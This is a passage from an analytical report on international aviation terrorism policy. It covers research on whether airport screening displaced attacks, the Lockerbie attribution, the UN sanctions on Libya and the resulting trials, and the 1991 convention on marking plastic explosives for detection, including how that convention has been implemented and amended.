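Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this with quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They modelled several kinds of attack together, so the number of kidnappings in one quarter could depend on earlier hijackings as well as earlier kidnappings. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and attacks on diplomats decreased, but assassinations, kidnappings and hostage sieges increased. Fortifying embassies similarly reduced sieges in the long run but increased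 assassinations.

Lum and colleagues combined the estimates from this and other studies. On average, airport screening was associated with 6.3 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The overall change was not statistically significant. These averages look more precise than they are, because they mix monthly with quarterly figures and several of the estimates come from the same researchers using much the same data. Lum and colleagues call the calculation illustrative. CrimeSolutions, a U.S. Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention measures, classes airport screening as "Promising" for reducing hijackings, with the caveat that the evidence may not apply to today's airports.

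The rise in kidnappings and assassinations may also have had other causes, such as a new guerrilla campaign or the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. The theory also fits only some hijackers. An organised group could turn to kidnapping, but someone who only wanted to get to Havana had little reason to attack an embassy.

Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, re-examined the question by following groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced. They found that some other kinds of attack increased, but that the benefits of screening sometimes spread to targets it was not meant to protect. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019), in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, still conclude from a broad review of research that defensive measures often push attacks elsewhere. Hsu and Apel's results suggest that this depends on the group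 and the target, so a prevented hijacking did not necessarily become a kidnapping.

### Could treaties have worked indirectly?

Landes's main result gives the treaties some support. If a higher chance of arrest deters hijackers, an agreement that gets them arrested after landing should deter them too. Dugan and colleagues found evidence that the risk of arrest after landing rose in Cuba. They estimate that the chance of success for a flight diverted there fell from 86 to 50 per cent after October 1970. They count a hijacking as successful if the hijacker reaches the destination and the authorities do not immediately arrest or kill him.

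Fewer successful hijackings could in turn mean fewer imitators. In a 1986 study described by Dugan and colleagues, Robert Holden estimated that each successful American hijacking for transport led to 0.75 further attempts on average, and each successful hijacking for extortion led to two. He found no such effect for unsuccessful attempts. A country that began arresting hijackers could therefore have prevented more hijackings than the number of arrests suggests.

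Cuba's withdrawal from the memorandum offers a possible test, because American airports kept their metal detectors after the agreement lapsed in April 1977. If the memorandum had been important in preventing hijackings, attempts to reach Cuba should then have risen more than other attempts did. Dugan and colleagues count 20 hijackings from American airports in 1980 and 21 in 1983, compared with two in 1973, so screening alone had not ended the problem. But these peaks came years after the memorandum lapsed, and the totals do not show how many of the hijackers wanted to reach Cuba.

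Treaties may also have helped screening spread. The Montreal Convention asked states to take practicable measures against sabotage but did not mention metal detectors. Most countries gradually adopted the detectors after the United States did. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Civil Aviation and the Aircraft Bomb* (1990) credited metal detectors and threats to boycott lax airports with making it harder for armed groups to board unnoticed. Those threats may have come more from commercial pressure than from treaty law.

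Hijackings from airports outside the United States are the best place to look for such an effect, since the hazard there fell by about half after early 1973. Dugan and colleagues had no data on when other countries introduced screening and did not include when countries joined the Hague Convention. With both sets of dates, a researcher could check whether members adopted screening earlier than similar countries outside the treaty, and whether hijackers stopped choosing a country after it joined, even when security at the departure airport had not changed.

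Ratification dates alone would not show whether the treaties reduced hijacking. Governments that already meant to punish hijackers were probably quicker to join, and some that joined did not keep their promises. *Terrorism in the Sky*, a chapter on the aviation treaties, concludes that the drafters were right to expect most states to ratify but less right to expect faithful compliance. Records of arrests, trials and extraditions would therefore be a better test of whether the treaties closed safe havens. The Hague Convention requires states to report the outcome of such cases to ICAO, but none of these studies used those reports.

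## How was Lockerbie attributed to Libya, and did pressure on Libya work?

Metal detectors that could find a hijacker's gun did not stop the bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103, which was in a suitcase in the hold. The aircraft left London Heathrow for New York on the evening of 21 December 1988. The bomb exploded 38 minutes after take-off, when the aircraft was at 31,000 feet over the Scottish town of Lockerbie (Kunzelman, 2026, *US judge eyes January trial date for Libyan man*). It killed all 259 people on board and 11 people on the ground. The bombing is still the worst terrorist attack in British history, according to BBC News' *The long wait for answers over the Lockerbie bombing grows longer*.

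### From Iran to Libya

Investigators first suspected the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine-General Command (PFLP-GC), a group based in Syria. The theory was that Iran might have paid the group to avenge Iran Air Flight 655, which an American warship, the USS Vincennes, had shot down in July 1988, killing 290 civilians. The suspicion had some basis, because two months before Lockerbie, West German police had arrested members of the group and found a bomb hidden in a radio-cassette player. The Lockerbie bomb was also hidden in a radio-cassette player.

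Two pieces of evidence led investigators to Libya. Police traced clothing from the bomb suitcase to a shop in Malta, and they matched a fragment of circuit board to timers that a Swiss company, MEBO, had supplied to Libya. In November 1991 Scottish and American prosecutors charged two Libyans, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Al Amin Khalifa Fhimah. Both men had worked for Libyan Arab Airlines, and the prosecutors described them as intelligence officers.

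Many people outside the investigation found the change of suspect hard to believe. *Bombing accused Masud confessed in 'safest place' say US prosecutors* (2025), a page on Scottish law professor Robert Black's blog The Lockerbie Case, reprints an article by Owen Schalk, who is sympathetic to the former Libyan government. Schalk sets out the main rival theory, that Washington and London blamed Libya because it was weaker than Iran and less likely to retaliate. This would explain why the two governments might have preferred a Libyan culprit, but it does not account for the timer or the clothes. The change was also less sudden than it looked, because investigators had been pursuing the timer evidence for more than a year before announcing the charges.

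Governments signed the convention on marking plastic explosives on 1 March 1991, eight months before anyone was charged with the Lockerbie bombing. They could agree that plastic explosives were too hard to detect without first agreeing on who was responsible for the bombing.

### Three Security Council resolutions

On 27 November 1991 Britain and the United States jointly demanded that Libya surrender everyone charged, disclose all it knew about the crime, hand over evidence including "all the remaining timers", pay compensation and accept responsibility for its officials' actions. France had made its own demands over the 1989 bombing of UTA Flight 772. The three governments then took the matter to the UN Security Council.

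| Resolution | Date | Legal force | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 731 | 21 January 1992 | Recommendation | Urged Libya to give a full response to the British, American and French requests |
| 748 | 31 March 1992 | Binding | Banned flights to and from Libya, sales of arms and aircraft parts, and servicing and new insurance for Libyan aircraft; cut Libyan diplomatic staff abroad |
| 883 | 11 November 1993 | Binding | Froze Libyan government funds abroad and banned sales of some oil equipment |

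The UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 748 (1992)* achieved what the G7 had mostly failed to organise after Bonn. Paragraph 7 deals with France's old objection about air agreements by calling on all states to apply the sanctions regardless of any earlier treaty, contract or permit. A committee of the Council could approve individual flights on humanitarian grounds. Ten members voted in favour and none against, while China, India, Morocco, Zimbabwe and Cape Verde abstained.

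Libya could not easily tell what would end the sanctions. It had to meet the three governments' requests and show "by concrete actions" that it had renounced terrorism, but the Council did not specify which actions would be enough. Resolution 883 was harsher but clearer about the suspects. The Council offered to suspend the sanctions once Libya surrendered the two men for trial in Britain or the United States and satisfied the French courts. The Council never banned oil sales, Libya's main source of income, probably because several European countries depended on Libyan oil.

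### Libya's case under the Montreal Convention

Libya argued that it was already doing what the law required. On 3 March 1992, before the first binding resolution, it sued Britain and the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states. All three countries were parties to the 1971 Montreal Convention on sabotage. Libya relied on Article 7, which requires a state holding a suspect to either extradite or prosecute them and lets that state choose which.

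The International Court of Justice's *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992) summarises Libya's argument. Libya had no extradition treaty with Britain, and Libyan law prohibited extraditing Libyan nationals. Libya had made sure the two men would stay available, opened a preliminary enquiry and passed the case to its prosecutors. It had also asked Britain for help with the investigation, which the convention obliges states to give one another, and Britain had refused. Libya concluded that Britain was the one breaking the convention, by using threats to force a surrender that the convention did not require.

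This was a strong reading of the convention, because Article 7 makes no exception for a government that prosecutors suspect of ordering the crime. But applying it meant asking Libya to investigate its own intelligence service, and Britain could hardly send its evidence to the people it suspected. Letting ordinary prosecutors decide whether to bring charges offers little protection if they answer to the government under suspicion.

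Libya asked for an urgent order to stop Britain and the United States from coercing it while the case continued. The judges heard the British case on 26 and 28 March. Three days later the Security Council adopted resolution 748, and the court had to decide whether the resolution took priority over the convention. Article 25 of the UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those under any other treaty. On 14 April, the day before the sanctions began, the court refused the order by eleven votes to five. Without rejecting Libya's reading of the convention, the judges held that, whatever the position before resolution 748, the rights Libya claimed were no longer suitable for protection by an urgent order.

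Critics thought the Council had changed the rules in the middle of a case. One speaker in the House of Lords complained that the Council had overridden the Montreal Convention procedure and "prejudged the outcome" at the court (Hansard, 1992). The timing supports the complaint. Britain answered that the dispute had always really been about the world's reaction to a government that had not responded to serious accusations of state terrorism, not about the convention.

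Libya did better at the next stage, when the judges in the International Court of Justice's *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1998) rejected Britain's answer and ruled by thirteen votes to three that the court could hear the dispute. They based this on the day Libya filed its case, when the only resolution in existence was 731, "a mere recommendation without binding effect". They left the effect of the two later, binding resolutions for a full hearing, which never took place because the governments agreed to drop the cases in September 2003 as part of a wider settlement. The court therefore never gave a final ruling on whether the Council could take away a choice that the Montreal Convention had given to Libya.

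### A Scottish court at Camp Zeist

In January 1994 Black proposed trying the two men under Scots law in a neutral country, with a panel of judges instead of a jury. Libya accepted the idea. Britain and the United States insisted on a trial in one of their own countries until August 1998, when they offered a trial in the Netherlands before three Scottish judges. By then support for the sanctions was weakening. In June the Organisation of African Unity had announced that its members would stop observing the flight ban from September unless the two governments accepted a trial in a third country. The Council endorsed the offer in resolution 1192, and the suspects arrived in the Netherlands on 5 April 1999. The UN suspended its sanctions the same day.

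The court sat at Camp Zeist, a former air base near Utrecht that the Dutch government placed under Scottish jurisdiction for the trial. The trial opened on 3 May 2000, according to *From Lockerbie to Zeist* (Black 2000). On the trial's 86th day, 31 January 2001, the judges found Megrahi guilty of murder and acquitted Fhimah.

The case against Fhimah had depended heavily on Abdul Majid Giaka, a Libyan who had worked at Malta's Luqa airport and informed for the CIA. Giaka claimed to have seen both men there with a brown suitcase on 20 December 1988. Fhimah's counsel, Richard Keen, pointed out that Giaka had not mentioned this until mid-1991 and that the story had become more detailed over time, according to the University of Glasgow's *Daily Report from Camp Zeist* (2001). The judges disbelieved almost everything Giaka had told them.

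Without Giaka, the evidence against Megrahi was circumstantial. The American Society of International Law's *The Lockerbie Trial Verdict* reduces it to four findings:

- Megrahi was a Libyan intelligence officer of fairly high rank;
- he had travelled on a false passport;
- he worked in military procurement and had dealings with MEBO;
- Tony Gauci, the Maltese shopkeeper, had identified him as the buyer of the clothes in the suitcase.

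The first three could have been true of other Libyan officers, so Gauci's evidence mattered most. But Gauci had only said that Megrahi resembled the buyer, and had earlier described someone older and taller. The prosecution also could not show how the suitcase got onto an aircraft in Malta. The judges acknowledged this difficulty but were satisfied by the evidence as a whole, and they inferred from it that the plot was Libyan.

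### Appeals and a review

Five Scottish judges heard Megrahi's first appeal at Camp Zeist in early 2002 and dismissed it on 14 March (High Court of Justiciary, *Opinion of the Court*, 2002). Megrahi then applied to the Scottish Criminal Cases Review Commission (SCCRC), an independent body that can send a conviction back to the appeal court.

In 2007 the Scottish Criminal Cases Review Commission (SCCRC) concluded that Megrahi might have suffered a miscarriage of justice. Its *Statement of Reasons* remained confidential until a newspaper published it in 2012. The trial judges had decided that the buyer visited Gauci's shop on 7 December 1988, when Megrahi was in Malta, but the commission found no reasonable basis for that date. It also thought that prosecutors should have given the defence several documents that bore on Gauci's reliability. It did not accept claims that investigators had planted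 or invented evidence.

Megrahi abandoned the new appeal in August 2009, shortly before the Scottish government released him because he had terminal cancer. Counting from his surrender, he had served about ten years of a life sentence with a minimum term of 27 years. He died in Tripoli in 2012, still protesting his innocence. His family brought a third appeal after the commission referred the case again. In January 2021 five judges unanimously refused it, as the Law Society of Scotland's *Lockerbie bombing accused's further appeal refused* reports. They rejected both the argument that no reasonable court could have convicted him and the complaint about the undisclosed Gauci documents.

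The conviction therefore stands, but the appeal judges did not retry the case. On the first ground, they had to decide whether a reasonable court could have reached this verdict, an easier test to meet than whether they would have reached it themselves. Some British relatives of the victims still do not accept the conviction. Many American relatives do, and BBC News reported that Megrahi's release had infuriated them.

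### The case against Masud

A trial in Washington may produce better evidence than Gauci's. In 2020 the United States charged a third Libyan, Abu Agila Mohammad Mas'ud Kheir Al-Marimi, usually known as Masud, with making the bomb. He has been in American custody since December 2022, has pleaded not guilty and faces up to life in prison if convicted.

The most important evidence is a confession that Masud allegedly made in Libya in 2012, after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi. In *Lockerbie bombing suspect's confession hangs in the balance amid claims of duress*, Combs describes the testimony of the Libyan investigator who took it. The investigator had been asking about other matters and had not expected Masud to bring up Lockerbie. According to the investigator, Masud said he had delivered the suitcase at the airport in Malta and later heard that the aircraft had exploded. Only written notes of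 the confession remain. The investigator said he had tried to record it on an old phone but the data were lost.

Masud's lawyers say that three masked men gave him a script in prison and threatened his family. Judge Dabney Friedrich heard both versions and on 6 August 2026 refused to exclude the confession. The US Department of Justice's *Trial Court Denies Defendant's Motion to Suppress his Statement* (2026) adds that she accepted a certified copy, which Scotland had supplied in 2017, in place of the original. A jury can still decide that the confession is false. If jurors believe it, they will have direct evidence that the bomb came through Malta, a claim that was the weakest part of the case against Megrahi.

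Health problems and the volume of evidence had already delayed the trial from May 2025 to April 2026 and then to August. Defence lawyers had more than 400,000 files to examine, according to The Week's *Lockerbie bombing and the long wait for justice*. On 24 August 2026, two days before jury selection, Friedrich postponed the trial again. The Associated Press' *Judge postpones US trial for Libyan man charged in 1988 bombing* (2026) reports that prosecutors had told the defence about new evidence only the previous Saturday. According to Arab News' *Lockerbie families face another agonizing wait as final suspect’s trial is delayed* (2026), neither side had previously known of the evidence, and neither has revealed what it is.

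In September Friedrich was considering 19 January 2027 for the start of jury selection, but first wanted to check that enough jurors would be available. She issued an amended pretrial order on 7 October, and ten days later extended witness subpoenas to the new trial date. The filings listed in the US Department of Justice's *PanAm 103 Case Information*, updated on 10 November, show that the two sides were still arguing over files from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. The defence was also challenging Masud's transfer to the United States, which it calls an illegal rendition. Black writes on The Lockerbie Case that a militia abducted Masud from his home and that no extradition took place. If that is right, American prosecutors obtained their suspect without extradition, which the aviation treaties were meant to make easier.

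### The settlement of 2003

The UN sanctions were still suspended, not lifted, after Megrahi's conviction. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion, or $10 million for each of the 270 people killed. It would pay 40 per cent when the UN lifted its sanctions, 40 per cent when the United States lifted its own, and the rest when the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. These terms gave the victims' families a financial interest in having the sanctions lifted.

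Libya also wrote to the Security Council, accepting responsibility for "the actions of its officials", almost the same words that Britain and the United States had demanded in 1991. It did not say that its government had ordered the bombing, so Combs goes too far in writing that Libya claimed responsibility for the attack. The following February the prime minister, Shukri Ghanem, told the BBC that Libya had paid to buy peace. The Libyan government withdrew the remark under American pressure.

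The Council lifted the sanctions on 12 September 2003. France had delayed the vote while it sought more money for the families of those killed on UTA Flight 772. France and the United States abstained.

### Did the sanctions change Libya's conduct?

Those who think the sanctions worked can point to the damage they did to Libya. Schalk cites an estimate that the country's oil industry lost between $18 billion and $33 billion from 1992 to 1999, and another, by the Libyan academic Mustafa Fetouri, of nearly $100 billion for the whole economy. Libyans who needed medical treatment abroad had to drive to Tunisia to catch a flight. Schalk argues that these losses persuaded Gaddafi and others to seek better relations with the West. The figures are uncertain, partly because the Libyan government's own file on its losses was destroyed in the 2011 war. But Schalk's conclusion that the sanctions changed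 Libyan policy is more credible because he condemns them.

The surrender of the suspects is harder to credit to sanctions alone. The most likely explanation is that sanctions made Libya willing to hand the men over to a foreign court, and that the neutral location made it politically possible for Gaddafi to do so. In 1992 Libya insisted on its right to try the men itself, but by 1994, after almost two years of sanctions, it had given up that position. The arrangement it accepted after holding out for seven years was close to the one it had agreed to in 1994. Britain and the United States therefore arguably made the decisive concession, and they made it when African governments were about to break the flight ban.

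Whether sanctions stopped Libyan terrorism is less clear. Neither Britain nor the United States has blamed Libya for bombing an airliner since UTA Flight 772, but that attack came two and a half years before the flight ban, so something else may already have changed Gaddafi's mind. Military force had a worse record. American aircraft bombed Libya in April 1986, and prosecutors have usually explained Lockerbie as revenge for that raid.

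The last dispute is over why Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003. Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq that March, which had shown Gaddafi what might happen to him. Others credit the secret talks that Libyan officials had been holding with the Americans and British since 1999. The UN sanctions had ended three months before the announcement, so they can't have been the immediate reason. But American sanctions were still in place, and Libya wanted American oil companies back.

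## How does the 1991 convention make plastic explosives detectable?

Dogs and vapour detectors find a bomb by sampling the air near it for molecules that have escaped from the explosive. Plastic explosives release very few, so the 1991 Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection requires them to contain a detection agent that dogs and instruments can find instead.

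The convention regulates plastic explosives, which armies, mining companies and construction companies use lawfully. Unlike the earlier aviation treaties, it creates no crime and contains no duty to extradite or prosecute.

### Adding a vapour

The convention's Technical Annex defines the explosives it covers. According to ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991), which contains the treaty text with later amendments, a product must meet all of these conditions:

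- it contains one or more high explosives that, in pure form, have a vapour pressure below 10⁻⁴ pascals at 25 °C;
- it contains a binder, a material that holds the mixture together;
- the mixture is malleable or flexible at normal room temperature.

Vapour pressure measures how readily a substance evaporates. It is the pressure the vapour reaches in a closed container once molecules return to the surface as fast as they leave it. Ordinary air pressure is about 100,000 pascals, a billion times the annex's limit. Even in a sealed container, fewer than one molecule in a billion would come from the explosive, and the proportion would be far lower in an airport's moving air.

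The annex originally offered manufacturers four detection agents and now offers three.

| Detection agent | Minimum share of the finished explosive, by mass | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Ethylene glycol dinitrate (EGDN) | 0.2% | None |
| 2,3-Dimethyl-2,3-dinitrobutane (DMNB) | 1.0% | Raised from 0.1% in December 2005 |
| para-Mononitrotoluene (p-MNT) | 0.5% | None |
| ortho-Mononitrotoluene (o-MNT) | No longer on the list | Deleted in March 2002 |

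A manufacturer needs to add only one of these agents and must spread it evenly through the product. An explosive whose normal formula already includes enough of one counts as marked.

The 2005 amendment raised the minimum concentration of DMNB from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, so a one-kilogram block marked with it must now contain at least 10 grams instead of 1. This moved DMNB from the lowest minimum in the table to the highest. The minimum applies at the time of manufacture, and DMNB evaporates readily, so it slowly escapes from the block. Ten grams should therefore last longer than one and give a detector more vapour to find.

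Marking helps only where someone checks for the agent. Dogs and commercially available vapour or particle detectors can find marked explosives, according to the International Trade Centre's guide to the convention. Governments knew in 1991 that some countries would struggle to introduce such equipment. In the Final Act, which records the conference's decisions (ICAO, 1991), they asked for more technical and financial help for those countries.

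### Semtex and resolution 635

The Lockerbie bomb contained Semtex, an explosive from a factory at Semtín in Czechoslovakia. Piera Valdés (2025), in *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur of the Legal Committee*, dates the first recorded use of Semtex in Britain to March 1972, when someone placed a device at the Jordanian ambassador's home in London. On the day of the Lockerbie bombing, police found about 48 kilograms of Semtex in a flat in Battersea, London. People who meant to use unmarked plastic explosive evidently already had it, and a rule about future production could not make that material easier to find.

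ICAO's Council responded within weeks with a resolution urging governments to speed up research on detecting explosives and to consider an international system for marking them. Piera Valdés dates the resolution to 31 January 1989, while the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' inventory entry on the convention (2010) puts it in February. A new group of specialists first met in March and concluded, before negotiators began writing a treaty, that an additive could make plastic explosives detectable.

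On 14 June 1989 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 635, which urged ICAO to intensify its work against aviation terrorism, especially on marking "plastic or sheet explosives". The resolution gave political support to a project ICAO had already started, but it did not oblige any government to mark explosives. Fifteen days later ICAO's Council gave the new treaty "the highest and overriding priority" in its legal work. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1989) reproduces the letter in which the Council's president, Assad Kotaite, reported the decision.

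The bombing of UTA Flight 772 came after these decisions, on 19 September 1989, the day ICAO's Assembly was due to open. At that session Britain, where Pan Am Flight 103 had come down, and Czechoslovakia, where the explosive came from, jointly proposed a treaty on unmarked plastic explosives. The Assembly asked for a meeting to draft one, preferably in the first half of 1990. The second bombing probably made governments more determined to agree on a treaty, but it wasn't why they first wanted one.

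ICAO's lawyers and specialists then met four times in 1990, once in a joint session, a schedule Piera Valdés calls unprecedented for the organisation. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, the only UN Secretary-General to have attended an ICAO treaty conference, opened the final conference in Montreal on 12 February 1991. ICAO lists Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and Iran among the drafting committee's members. Delegates adopted the text by consensus on 1 March, and 41 states signed it the same day.

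The 1991 convention was signed 26 months after the attack that prompted it, compared with 19 months for the 1971 Montreal Convention. By that measure, Piera Valdés is wrong to call it the fastest negotiation of any ICAO treaty. It was still notably fast, because the 1971 negotiators could copy most of their text from the Hague Convention, while ICAO had no precedent in 1991 for a treaty on this subject, as Mali's delegate pointed out.

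### What the negotiators left out

A.W.G. Kean, the rapporteur who prepared the first proposals, wanted the convention to resemble its predecessors by creating new international offences, with provisions on prosecution and extradition. The offences would have covered failing to take the required measures or undermining them. Both the legal subcommittee and the full Legal Committee rejected this. Some negotiators thought that merely possessing unmarked explosives was not serious enough to be an international crime, and existing treaties already covered bombing an aircraft. Leaving out criminal offences also avoided another argument about extradition.

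The main dispute was over which explosives to include. Several states wanted the treaty to cover more than plastic explosives, and some wanted it to include ways of identifying an explosive's manufacturer. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, accepted starting with plastic explosives but wanted the option of adding others that terrorists used. The Soviet Union, the United States, China, Cuba, France and Japan were among the states that opposed a wider scope. They argued that the specialists had tested marking only on plastic and sheet explosives, and that a narrow treaty would attract members quickly. If specialists later identified other explosives of concern, governments could add a protocol.

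The opponents had the better case on the science, because a binding duty to mark a product makes little sense until someone has shown that marking works. Their argument about speed held up less well. John Augustin, an ICAO legal officer at the conference, wrote that delegates seemed to prefer quick entry into force to a possibly more effective treaty in the longer term. The treaty then took more than seven years to enter into force, although a broader one might have taken even longer.

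### The duties on factories, borders and old stock

Each state party must prohibit and prevent the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives in its territory. In practice, this usually means passing a law that binds manufacturers. The state must also stop unmarked explosives from entering or leaving the country. Military and police authorities may still move old unmarked stock across borders under state control, for example for a joint exercise, if the purpose is compatible with the convention.

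Old stock was harder to deal with because governments and companies already owned large amounts of unmarked explosives. The convention requires strict control over who holds these explosives and sets deadlines for holders to destroy them, use them up for a legitimate purpose, mark them or make them permanently ineffective.

| Unmarked explosive | What the state must ensure |
|---|---|
| Old stock in civilian hands | Disposal within three years |
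| Old stock held by the military or police, outside finished devices | Disposal within fifteen years |
| Old stock already built into military devices | No deadline for disposal |
| New production | Destruction as soon as possible, unless an exemption applies |
| Limited quantities for authorised research, detection training, equipment testing or forensic work | No disposal while used for that purpose |

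Military devices include shells, bombs, mines, missiles and grenades made exclusively for military or police use. A producer state (one where plastic explosives are made) may also build new unmarked explosive into such devices during its first three years under the convention. After that, the exemption covers only devices that already exist. The explosive inside them can stay unmarked for as long as the devices last, so the convention does not require the elimination of all unmarked plastic explosive.

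Each state's deadlines run from the date the convention took effect for that state. According to ICAO's list of parties, this was 21 June 1998 for Algeria and 25 August 2007 for Australia. Algeria therefore had until June 2001 to deal with civilian stock and until June 2013 to deal with military and police stock. Australia's deadlines were August 2010 and August 2022. A state that joined at the end of 2026 would have until early 2042 to dispose of its military stock.

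Piera Valdés thinks fifteen years may have been too long. The allowance gave armies time to use up explosives they had already bought, and it may have made their governments more willing to join. But for most of the convention's history, it also let some members lawfully hold large unmarked stocks that someone might steal or sell.

### Why it took seven years to enter into force

The convention needed 35 ratifications to enter into force, including at least five from producer states. The Hague and Montreal Conventions had needed only ten, from any states. Each state must declare whether it is a producer when it joins, so that ICAO can count the producers.

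The condition about producers suits a treaty that works by changing how factories make explosives. If 35 countries without an explosives industry had joined, the convention would have bound them without changing how anyone made the product. The condition also let a government with a manufacturer to protect ratify knowing that at least four other producer states would face the same costs.

The convention took effect on 21 June 1998, the sixtieth day after it had enough members overall and enough producer states among them. The last ratification it needed must have arrived on 22 April that year. Algeria had joined in November 1996, 19 months before the convention bound it. The entry date alone doesn't show whether the delay came from a shortage of members or of producers.

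Manufacturing states could start marking explosives under their own laws before the convention took effect in 1998, and the conference's Final Act called on them to do so as soon as possible. But until it took effect, the convention would not have protected them against competitors who saved money by selling unmarked explosives.

### Changing the list of agents

Explosives chemistry changes faster than treaties do, so the negotiators made the annex much easier to amend than the rest of the convention. They also created the International Explosives Technical Commission, made up of 15 to 19 experts in making, detecting or researching explosives. ICAO's Council appoints them for three-year terms from the parties' nominees.

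If the commission decides that the minimum for an agent is too low, it recommends a new figure to the Council, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. If the Council agrees, it sends the proposal to all parties, which have 90 days to comment. After the commission considers their comments, the Council can formally propose the change for adoption. Unless five or more parties object in writing within another 90 days, the change is adopted and normally takes effect 180 days later for every party that did not object.

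A party that says nothing is therefore treated as having agreed, whereas an ordinary amending treaty would not bind it. A party that objects can remain unbound by the change and accept it later. If five or more parties object, the proposal goes back to the commission, and the Council may also call a conference of all the parties.

This procedure produced both changes to the table of detection agents. The deletion of o-MNT took effect less than four years after the convention did, and the higher minimum for DMNB followed in 2005. Getting approval from 35 parliaments would very likely have taken longer for either change.

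The main body of the convention has no amendment procedure. ICAO's staff offered the 1991 conference a draft clause, and Japan proposed a stricter one that would have required ratification by two-thirds of the parties, including at least five producer states, before an amendment took effect. The United States and Germany opposed Japan's plan. Several states wanted no clause because they thought the general law of treaties was enough and worried about confusion with the procedure for amending the annex. Argentina "did not anticipate any future need to amend the convention itself". That confidence now looks misplaced, because extending the convention beyond plastic explosives would take a full ICAO negotiation and a new round of ratifications.

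### Who has joined, and do producers comply?

The convention had 143 parties in April 2010. Eight other governments had signed it but still not ratified it that year. By June 2024 it had 156 parties, of which 25 had declared themselves producers, according to ICAO's *Review of the Role of the International Explosives Technical Commission* (2024). Piera Valdés reported the same total in September 2025. About 37 of ICAO's 193 members had therefore not joined. Angola, for example, does not appear on ICAO's list of parties.

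These totals are lower than the 189 parties to the Montreal Convention, but a state that stays out does less harm if it makes no explosives. Such a country can get marked explosives by buying from suppliers that mark them, even if its own controls are weak. The Dutch government's Treaty Database records that when Andorra joined the 1991 convention in 2006, it declared that it could not effectively control imported explosives and promised to buy them from other parties.

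It is difficult to establish whether the producers mark all their plastic explosives. Piera Valdés writes that most manufacturing states have joined the convention and that it has substantially reduced unmarked stocks. Elsewhere he concludes that governments have probably put it into practice only to a limited extent. He supports this more pessimistic view with ICAO figures from 1999 and 2000, when only 45 and then 50 states reported having laws to implement the aviation security treaties. Those figures date from soon after the convention took effect and cover the aviation treaties in general, so they are poor evidence about the 25 countries whose factories matter most today. No production or stockpile figures support the more optimistic view.

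ICAO has no power to inspect factories, count stocks or confirm that a government has destroyed what it promised to destroy. Parties must keep its Council informed of the measures they take, but the information comes from the governments themselves. Piera Valdés contrasts this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an international organisation carries out on-site inspections. If one party suspects another of cheating, it can ask for arbitration and eventually go to the International Court of Justice, unless either of them opted out of that procedure when it joined, as Algeria did.

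In 2021 ICAO asked governments whether they were complying with the convention, what difficulties they had, and how well screening equipment found unmarked explosives. The answers were too poor for the commission to draw useful conclusions. ICAO therefore still lacked basic information about the convention's results two decades after the first member states should have had no civilian stocks of unmarked explosives left.

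### Homemade explosives and newer detectors

Marking also doesn't cover explosives made outside regulated factories. Piera Valdés writes that terrorists have increasingly turned to homemade explosives, often made from dual-use inputs. No manufacturer adds a detection agent to these, and an export ban on unmarked plastic explosives doesn't affect people who don't buy them.

This shift could mean that the convention worked, if attackers changed materials because plastic explosives had become harder to get or easier to find. But groups without a state supplier might have made their own explosives anyway. Choosing between these explanations would require evidence of why attackers changed materials. Piera Valdés treats the shift as a weakness of the treaty but thinks it unfair to blame the drafters for not foreseeing it. In 1991 they were dealing with an explosive that had just destroyed two airliners.

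Screening has also changed. The commission acknowledged in 2022 that airports worldwide use many detection methods, which rely only partly on the agents. Police and forensic laboratories may rely on the agents more, in some cases entirely. Marked plastic explosives are still easier to find, but an airport that searched only for the agents would miss old, unmarked stock and homemade explosives.

### The experts and the explosives nobody added

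In its Final Act, the 1991 conference asked ICAO's Council to study, "as a matter of high priority", the marking of explosives of concern other than plastic explosives. The studies were meant to lead, if needed, to "an appropriate comprehensive legal regime". The United States also suggested at the conference letting the new commission consider whether further treaties would be desirable, but other delegations did not take up the idea.

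No comprehensive regime followed, and the convention still covers only plastic explosives. Neither of the two changes to the annex added another type. The specialist group that the Final Act had kept going was dissolved in 2010, and a working group of ICAO's Aviation Security Panel took over its functions. In 2021, thirty years after the conference had asked for urgent study of the problem, the commission noted again that the threat came from a wider range of explosives.

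The commission first met in December 1999. The convention requires at least one session a year unless the Council directs otherwise. In 2011 the Council decided to call sessions only when necessary, and the commission did not meet between November 2010 and May 2021. It has recommended no substantive change to the annex since the one that took effect in 2005. In November 2022 the Council agreed to an outside study of the commission's usefulness, according to ICAO's *Summary of Decisions* (2022). In March 2024 the Council dropped the study because it lacked money and had more pressing work, and concluded that the commission had fulfilled its original role.

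That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the text, because the commission's task is to evaluate technical developments, and these have not stopped. The Council's better argument is that ICAO already gets its advice on detection technology from the newer working group, which can consider every kind of explosive. But the working group has no role in amending the annex. Piera Valdés warns that abolishing the commission without redesigning the convention would make the annex impossible to amend, so governments could no longer bring new kinds of plastic explosive under the treaty.

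ICAO has not found an easy way out. ICAO's *Report of the Legal Commission on the General Section* (2025) records four options that Piera Valdés put to governments that September:

- the Council could abolish the commission by its own decision;
- a conference of the parties could consider the matter;
- governments could formally amend the convention;
- ICAO's Assembly could adopt a resolution interpreting it.

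Piera Valdés acknowledges that the convention gives neither the Council nor a conference of the parties express power to abolish the commission. A formal amendment would be legally safer, but adopting one would take two or three years, and states would then have to ratify it. Governments chose none of the four options. ICAO's *Provisional Agenda of the 40th Session of the Legal Committee* returned the question to the committee in October 2026.

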